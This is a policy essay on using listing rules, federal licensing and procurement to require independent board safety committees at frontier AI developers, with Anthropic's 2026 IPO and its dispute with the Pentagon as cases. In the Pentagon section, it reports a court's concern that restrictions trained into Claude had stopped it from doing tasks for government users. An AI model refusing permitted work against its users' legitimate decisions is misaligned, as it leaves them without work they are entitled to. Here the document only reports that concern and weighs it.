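Clause (a)(3) is a problem even when nobody defies the committee, because a member who took no fee but whose spouse joined the company might vote on every release for most of a year. If the SEC also copied the phase-in period, a newly listed developer could go a year without a fully independent committee. Audit committees can tolerate these delays because accounts follow a yearly cycle, but a developer may release several models in a year.

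A better draft would give a company up to a year to fill a committee seat, but bar it from releasing a frontier model until the seat is filled. Since delay would hold up its own releases, the company would probably find a director within weeks. A company that releases a model against the committee's decision should get no cure period. Exchanges can write rules that act this quickly, as NYSE American has done with its new price rule, which will suspend trading after a single closing price that is too low.

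Even an immediate suspension would come after the release, though, and this is where the exchanges differ most from the gatekeepers Kraakman had in mind. When an underwriter refuses to take part in a fraudulent offering, the offering usually fails. Delisting a company with doubtful accounts has a similar but weaker effect, since it keeps many investors from buying shares based on those accounts. But a company can release a model without a listing, so an exchange could only impose a financial cost afterward, which shareholders would bear.

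### Anthropic on Nasdaq

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to list on Nasdaq. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on November 18, trading began the next day, and the offering closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering before costs. It raised another $26 billion by selling non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Broadcom.

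The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. An LLC of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Controlled status does not exempt Anthropic from the audit committee rules, but the company can use the ordinary phase-in for new listings. If it does, a majority of its audit committee must be independent by February 16, 2027, and every member by November 18, 2027.

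Anthropic may not need the extra time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed six directors and one vacancy in early October. Dario and Daniela Amodei are executives, so they cannot serve on the audit committee. The other four could, if they pass the fee and control tests, and one of them, Chris Liddell, is a former finance chief of Microsoft. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect four of the seven directors and put three of these four on the board. Rule 10A-3 does not disqualify them for this, because it does not cover an affiliate's designees.

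Anthropic also has a board committee on safety and risk, which helps oversee the safety and security of its models, according to Sharma. The committee probably would not meet (b)(2). Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The assessment needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other developers' systems already pose.

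Rijo (2026) reported on November 3, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that Anthropic had added text on AI safety to its prospectus in an amended filing. Even so, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed for the article, did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

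The trust is a stronger check than most companies have, since it can replace most of the board, but it can affect releases only indirectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In July 2026 the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, an economist and former Federal Reserve chair, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). He is a distinguished choice, but not well suited to interpreting safety test results.

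Anthropic's arrangements largely lack an outside enforcer. A listing rule would provide one in Nasdaq, which would not need to own shares. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares have no general vote and so apparently would not count toward that threshold.

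Nasdaq might not use this power. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a private funding round in May 2026. If delisting cut that by the 8.5 percent estimated in the 1990 study, shareholders would lose about $82 billion in a day, nearly five times Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of such a loss is easily enough to make a company accept a 90-day delay, unless the delay would let a rival take the lead permanently. But the threat would be hard to believe, because Nasdaq would have to inflict that loss on one of its most valuable customers over a decision it was not competent to judge.

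The threat of delisting also loses some force once a company has sold its shares. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, and it would not have to return any of that if it were delisted. The company has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, so it may well need investors again. But the exchange probably had the most leverage over it on November 18.

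OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already has something closer to (b)(2), and no exchange was involved. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker describes. The chief executive or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and the committee must intervene to stop it. If OpenAI listed, the committee would not count under a literal reading of the model clause because it sits in the foundation. The clause would need an exemption like the one Rule 10A-3 gives foreign boards of auditors.

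### Which developers the rule would reach

The clause would cover most of the leading American developers. Anthropic and Meta are listed, as is Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The clause would not cover Chinese developers with no US listing, such as DeepSeek, or OpenAI, which was still private when Anthropic became the first major AI lab to reach an IPO, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A private developer that disliked the rule could put off listing for a long time, because private investors now supply sums that companies once had to raise on a stock exchange. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its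 May round, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. Alphabet and Meta could not realistically leave the exchanges, but either could move its AI work into a private company and keep a minority stake. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic, for example, would not have brought Anthropic under the rule while it was private. The rule would therefore give the developers that most need a safety committee, those that expect to quarrel with it, a reason to stay private.

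## Licensing: a government agency as gatekeeper for AI developers

Congress could require any company to get a license from a federal agency before training or releasing a model above a certain size, and make an independent safety committee a condition of the license. A developer could avoid an exchange's rules by staying private, but it would still need the license if it wanted to sell a model that large.

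### How a license would carry the requirement

The developer would apply for a license before training its first model above the threshold. Its application would name the committee's members, disclose their ties to the company, and include the committee's charter and budget. Once licensed, the company would report every change in the committee and send the agency a record of the committee's vote before each release. Inspectors could read the minutes and question members without executives in the room. If they found a breach, the agency could order a correction, fine the company, delay its next release, or suspend or revoke the license.

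Under the exchange approach, Nasdaq would make these decisions and the SEC would supervise Nasdaq. Under licensing, the agency would make them itself, and a company that objected could go to court. Releasing a model without the committee's vote would also be illegal, so the government could ask a judge to block the release, while an exchange could only punish the company afterward.

The Administrative Procedure Act already gives license holders something like a cure period. An agency must normally give them written notice and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license. It can skip this step if the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. This rule suits a safety committee better than Nasdaq's timetable does, because a company whose chief executive deliberately overrode the committee would probably get no time to comply.

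Congress would also have to decide what the agency reviews. The agency could check only that the committee is independent and voted for the release, or it could also evaluate the model. Checking only the committee is much cheaper but, like an exchange's checks, would not catch a committee that approves everything.

### Bank regulators and audit committees

Congress directly required banks to have audit committees more than a decade before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 36 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, added in 1991, generally requires larger insured banks to have an audit committee of outside directors who are independent of management. At the largest banks, the committee must include people with banking or financial expertise, have access to its own lawyers, and exclude the bank's large customers. Rule 10A-3 does not exclude large customers, so the bank rule is a useful precedent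 for keeping a supplier like Broadcom off Anthropic's audit committee.

A bank needs a charter from the federal government or a state, and nearly every bank also needs federal deposit insurance. Regulators examine banks regularly and keep permanent teams at the largest ones. When a bank is in trouble, it must give its regulator 30 days' notice before adding a director, and the regulator can reject the choice.

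Examiners usually begin with written findings that the bank must address. If it doesn't, they can issue formal orders, impose fines, and remove directors and executives. They can also limit what the bank does. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until June 2025. An AI regulator could cap the computing power a developer uses for training until the developer's safety committee works properly. That would hurt the company without cutting off existing customers.

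Regulators almost never revoke a charter or end a bank's insurance over governance alone. Banks that lose their charters have usually failed financially, as five did in 2023. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. When regulators have many mild sanctions available, they can easily keep postponing the severe ones.

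### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, regulates governance further down the organization. Its rules require the people who check quality at a plant to report to managers senior enough to give them "independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The operators who handle a reactor's controls also need individual licenses.

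Older plant licenses also typically required companies to have a group that reviewed safety questions. The group consisted largely of technical experts and advised a senior executive. Under the NRC's standard terms, people responsible for running the plant could make up only a minority of its quorum. In the 1990s the NRC let companies move this requirement out of the license and into their quality programs. AI regulators could consider this model because it prioritizes expertise over the kind of independence Rule 10A-3 requires. A board committee might do its job better with a group like this reporting to it.

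| Sanction | Banks | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Supervisory finding | Notice of violation, closer inspection |
| Fine | Daily civil penalties | Daily civil penalties |
| Action against individuals | Removal, ban from banking | Ban from licensed work |
| Limit on the business | Cap on growth or activities | Order to shut down until the problem is fixed |
| Loss of permission | End of charter or insurance | Revocation of license |

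The NRC appears never to have revoked a commercial power reactor's operating license over poor performance, but it has ordered long shutdowns. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and the company replaced its top executives.

The NRC has also hesitated to shut down a plant. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of December so that workers could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed largely to spare the owner expense. Officials without a profit motive also hesitate to impose a very expensive sanction on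 uncertain evidence, so listing fees are not the only reason exchanges are reluctant to delist companies.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

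Of these bills, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

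Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Proposal | Control over models | Who evaluates them |
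|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Models must meet federal standards; government can block release | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Amodei's outline | Government can block risky training | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies |

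None of these proposals makes a board safety committee a main feature. For example, the earlier version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies must hire a licensed verification organization to assess their safety practices, including their governance, and report at least every six months.

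The bill has several protections for evaluators' independence. The government can revoke a verifier's license for a conflict of interest, and the verifier must send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The bill also requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. But the bill requires "the developer" to hire both the auditor and the verifier, without reserving the choice for independent directors. The chief executive could therefore choose both, much like the arrangement for financial auditors that Congress ended in 2002. Sending the report directly to the government helps, but an executive could still look for the most agreeable licensed firm. Adding one sentence that gives the choice to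 a committee of independent directors would fix much of this.

The July text might let the regulator require a committee without that sentence. It directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover "internal governance practices", and a regulator could read that phrase to include a board committee. After *Business Roundtable*, though, relying on such a general phrase to decide who sits on a company's board would be unwise, so Congress should explicitly require a committee if it wants one.

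The bill also requires large developers to register and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This resembles a license, but the agency collects information instead of judging whether the company deserves permission. Failing to register carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. Developers that breach the bill's transparency duties can be fined up to $1 million a day, about half a percent of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026. Such fines would matter less to a leading developer than the power to suspend a model's development or deployment, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described in its account of the July bill.

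None of the bills has much time left in this Congress. The original FRONTIER Act has been with two House committees since July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on December 3. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, which would give its sponsors a chance to add a committee.

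### California and the European Union

State lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure over licensing. In September 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. After the controversy over SB 1047, state bills shifted toward transparency and away from liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois all emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

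SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for implementing it, but the company chooses those practices. The law does not require a board committee or approval before release.

It comes closest to Rule 10A-3 in how it handles complaints. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. The board gets the information, but so do executives who may want to play it down, and no independent director is responsible for following it up.

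The FRONTIER Act's wording on governance closely follows California's. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If California treated an independent committee as normal good practice, a federal agency might well do the same.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not require a board committee or approval before release, although the European Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, and accepts a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, as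 one way to do so. It does not apply anything like Rule 10A-3's tests of independence.

### Applying the six tests

| Test | Licensing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs what the gatekeeper controls | Pass | It cannot lawfully train or release a frontier model without a license |
| The firm cannot easily go elsewhere | Mostly pass | Staying private does not help, but foreign developers can publish models online |
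| The gatekeeper can check compliance cheaply | Partly pass | Inspectors can see minutes and staff, but judging a model is expensive |
| The firm can cure a breach | Mostly pass | It can replace a director, but may be unable to undo a release |
| The sanction is credible | Mostly pass | The agency can hold up one model without closing the company |
| Someone supervises the gatekeeper | Partly pass | Courts and Congress can intervene, but political pressure can also come from above |

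Licensing beats listing most clearly on the first and fifth tests. An agency can hold a single release until the company complies, which is expensive enough to matter and limited enough for the agency to use. A threat to revoke the license would be about as hard to believe as a threat to delist Anthropic.

The second test also depends on having a single licensing agency. American banks can choose among regulators. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and, like exchanges, earned fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. If several agencies could license AI models, developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient one.

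### Expertise and delay

The government may not have enough people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a proposed release gate run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The gate would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, so the office would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. But the institute suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

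A license that depends only on the committee avoids much of this problem, because lawyers and bank-style examiners can check directors' ties and attend meetings. It would also take far less time for each release. But somebody still has to judge the model, and independent directors are not necessarily experts. They would need good outside evaluators, whom the committee should choose and the agency could vet.

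If the agency also approves each model, the committee's vote may become a formality, because directors could reasonably see little reason to reject a model the Commerce Department has accepted. I think this would be less likely if the committee voted first and sent the agency its reasons, including any dissent.

Delay is the usual complaint about licensing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem, although its emergency powers would begin almost at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, approved no construction of new ones between 1978 and February 2012, though weak demand and high costs explain much of that gap.

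Congress could set a deadline for each decision, and drug regulation offers a useful example. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The risk is that an overworked agency lets a dangerous AI model through because it didn't finish its review in time. A committee vote would provide some protection in that case, so there is reason to require one even if the agency reviews models itself.

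### Capture and political control

Established companies may welcome a license that keeps competitors out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

High thresholds partly answer this objection. A startup would not face the July FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties until it had spent $10 billion on AI in three years, and by then it could afford three independent directors. However, the July text lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods produced dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds.

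Companies can also capture a law by making it weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, examined a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than under existing law. This kind of capture seems the more immediate danger, since a handful of companies have most of the expertise lawmakers need. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in urging senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

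Political control is harder to guard against. An official could refuse a license because a model gives answers the president dislikes, or because its developer has criticized the government. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary appoints the official in charge. An independent commission would offer only some protection. President Trump removed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, before his term ended.

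A licensing requirement could also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts are especially skeptical of rules that require permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption code for that reason, although the full court withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case. Courts might treat a model's weights differently, since a model can be used to perform tasks as well as to communicate. Congress could reduce both problems by limiting refusals to defined catastrophic risks and requiring written reasons that a court can review quickly. A committee requirement is safer still, because it does not depend on the content of the model's output.

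Rejecting a licensing requirement would not keep politics out either. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how the Trump administration's attitude changed sharply after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The president then signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may find a voluntary review hard to refuse, and a statute would at least give the developer deadlines and a right to appeal.

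### Developers abroad

An American licensing requirement can cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, so a developer could not escape it just by moving its headquarters. The EU's AI Act already applies to American developers this way. But if a company in China publishes a model's weights, Americans can download them, and an agency in Washington cannot inspect the company's board or delay the release.

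Opponents can fairly argue that a license would slow American developers but not some of their rivals. The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Requiring three independent directors and a recorded vote would take very little time, but a 90-day federal review of every model might erase much of the American developers' lead. Even the longer review could be worthwhile if the American models were the most dangerous ones, but it would not be worth the delay if people could already download a comparable model for free.

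## Procurement: the government as customer

The federal government could also refuse to buy AI from any developer without a suitable safety committee. This would be less intrusive than requiring a license to release a model, but easier to ignore, because a developer that disliked the condition could keep selling to everyone else.

### How a contract would carry the requirement

Congress could set the condition by statute, or officials could add a clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Before winning a contract, a developer would certify that its committee met the standard. It would then have to maintain the committee and report breaches until the contract ended. Agencies often buy models through cloud providers and defense contractors, so the clause would have to apply to the developer even when another company is the seller.

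If the committee did not meet the requirements, the agency would normally give the company at least ten days to fix the problem before terminating the contract for default. For serious misconduct, the government can suspend a company from new federal contracts during an investigation, usually for up to a year, or debar it, usually for up to three years. A company gets notice and 30 days to respond before it is debarred, but it can respond to a suspension only after the suspension begins. Both measures are meant to protect the government, not to punish the company, so a company that has already replaced the offending director has a good argument for staying eligible.

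The False Claims Act adds a threat the exchanges lack. A company that knowingly lies to get paid owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, so a clerk who processed secret payments to a committee member would have a financial reason to report them. But the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the lie must matter to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knew about a defective committee and kept paying, any later case would be much weaker.

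A president could try to impose the condition by executive order, under a statute on efficient purchasing. That would be quick, but courts could block the order and a later president could revoke it. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden's use of that statute to require vaccinations at contractors.

### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

The Pentagon already makes suppliers prove that they meet a standard before they can win certain contracts. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but at first they mostly graded themselves. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. Its own consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case.

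The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside checks. The Pentagon scheduled it in four phases:

| Starting date | What new contracts can require |
|---|---|
| November 10, 2025 | Mainly self-assessments |
| November 10, 2026 | Outside assessments for many contractors with sensitive information |
| November 10, 2027 | Government assessments for the most sensitive work |
| November 10, 2028 | The full program in all applicable contracts |

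A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110, with mostly minor gaps, can receive a conditional certificate. It then has 180 days to close the gaps before the certificate lapses. An executive must affirm compliance every year. A committee clause could work the same way, letting a developer bid with one empty seat but not with a member who takes consulting fees. The cure period would be much shorter than Nasdaq's longest.

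CMMC also has some weaknesses that a committee clause should avoid. Contractors choose and pay their outside assessors. The Pentagon announced the program in 2019 and took six years to start putting it into contracts. The program exempts purchases of purely off-the-shelf products, and a similar exemption in a committee clause could exclude many of the models the government buys.

An older security rule comes closer to regulating boards. When a foreign company controls an American contractor that does classified work, the Pentagon can require the contractor to have outside directors whom it has approved and who have no earlier ties to either company. The board must also have a permanent Government Security Committee. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British defense company, operates under such an arrangement. This is a precedent for using contracts to decide who sits on a board committee,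 although it covers only a small group of companies with the unusual problem of foreign control.

### What federal AI buyers require now

The main government-wide rules are two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies' contracts must also protect government data and avoid dependence on one vendor. These duties fall mostly on the agency, and none concerns the developer's board.

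A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that fails to comply after a reasonable time to fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

The Pentagon has moved toward fewer restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The term left no room for limits that a developer's safety committee might want to set, though it did not address how developers govern themselves.

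### How much federal money is at stake

Anthropic's largest known direct federal contract was a Pentagon agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company's revenue grew so fast in 2026 that the contract's share of it depends heavily on the date used. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a yearly rate of $47 billion that the company stated in May. The table multiplies quarterly figures by four and includes rough comparisons for OpenAI and Google, which also had Pentagon agreements of up to $200 million. OpenAI's agreement was to last about a year, and Google's is assumed to be the same length.

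| Developer | Most the contract could pay in a year | Yearly revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $100 million | $19.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $100 million | $47 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $100 million | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $200 million | About $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Alphabet (Google), 2025 | $200 million | About $400 billion | 0.05% |

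These contract values are ceilings, and they leave out sales through partners and to other agencies. But even if Anthropic's federal sales were ten times as large, they would be only 1.5 percent of its latest revenue. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to civilian agencies for $1, presumably because they wanted the users and the endorsement more than the money.

A committee clause would have far more force if it covered purchases by the government's contractors as well as the government's own. Anthropic told the California court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement and about a tenth of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue.

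### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, it asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

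On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies started cutting off Claude the same day. The formal designation followed on March 3 under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

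Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures on March 26 and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had already described a much narrower designation, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

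In April the other court, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

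| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the statute cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was it enough to hear Anthropic afterward? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes |

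The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes and partly because they read the Pentagon's motives differently. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have acted on the petition yet, so the designation the panel upheld still stands.

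### The government's argument

The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. Elected governments are supposed to decide how armed forces use lawful weapons, and a supplier that can forbid some uses takes part of that decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, a commander would understandably object.

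The D.C. Circuit also stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. During a dispute over a military operation abroad, the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work as needed. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing a model beforehand cannot rule out every unwelcome refusal.

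The facts in the California case weaken this argument but don't refute it. Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon tested each model, decided when to deploy it, and had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

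The government's concerns gave it a good reason to buy from another company, as Anthropic accepted it could, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

### Fast harm, and pressure to remove safeguards

The dispute shows how quickly a government can hurt a developer. Within a week of the president's order, the Treasury had removed Claude and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access to it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

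The lasting damage is harder to judge. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, but Judge Lin had blocked the broadest measures after four weeks, and nobody knows how many customers would have left if she had not.

The Pentagon used this pressure to remove limits on its own use of the product. A military buyer has a conflict of interest that stock exchanges do not, because it may want a model to do what a safety committee would forbid. An exchange may want to keep a company's listing fees, but it gains nothing if the company's audit committee is weak.

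The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make this worse. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. The majority read "deny" in the statute's definition to mean simply declining to allow something. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that this reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

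Suppose a company's safety committee has a model retrained to refuse to help with certain cyberattacks. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could perhaps call that a supply chain risk, even if another law required the company to have the committee. A procurement statute would need to bar exclusion based solely on a committee's good-faith safety decision. Agencies could still decline to buy the model.

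### Applying the six tests

| Test | Procurement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs what the gatekeeper controls | Mostly fail | Known direct contracts are a tiny share of revenue, though contractors' business matters more |
| The firm cannot easily go elsewhere | Fail | It can sell to private and foreign customers |
| The gatekeeper can check compliance cheaply | Partly pass | Certificates, audits and whistleblowers can expose a bad committee, but not every bad decision |
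| The firm can cure a breach | Pass | It can replace a director and keep or regain its eligibility |
| The sanction is credible | Partly pass | An agency can refuse a new contract cheaply, but may depend on a model it already uses |
| Someone supervises the gatekeeper | Partly pass | Courts and Congress can intervene, but judges often defer on national security |

Procurement does worst on the first two tests, which matter most for a developer that would rather lose federal business than accept a committee. It might still work on developers that need only a small incentive, because three independent directors cost very little and a $100 million contract is worth having even for a company with $68 billion in revenue.

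The fifth test is less straightforward than the Pentagon's speed suggests. In April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the California court. An agency that wants the best model will be tempted to overlook a problem with the developer's board.

### What the exchange rules could add

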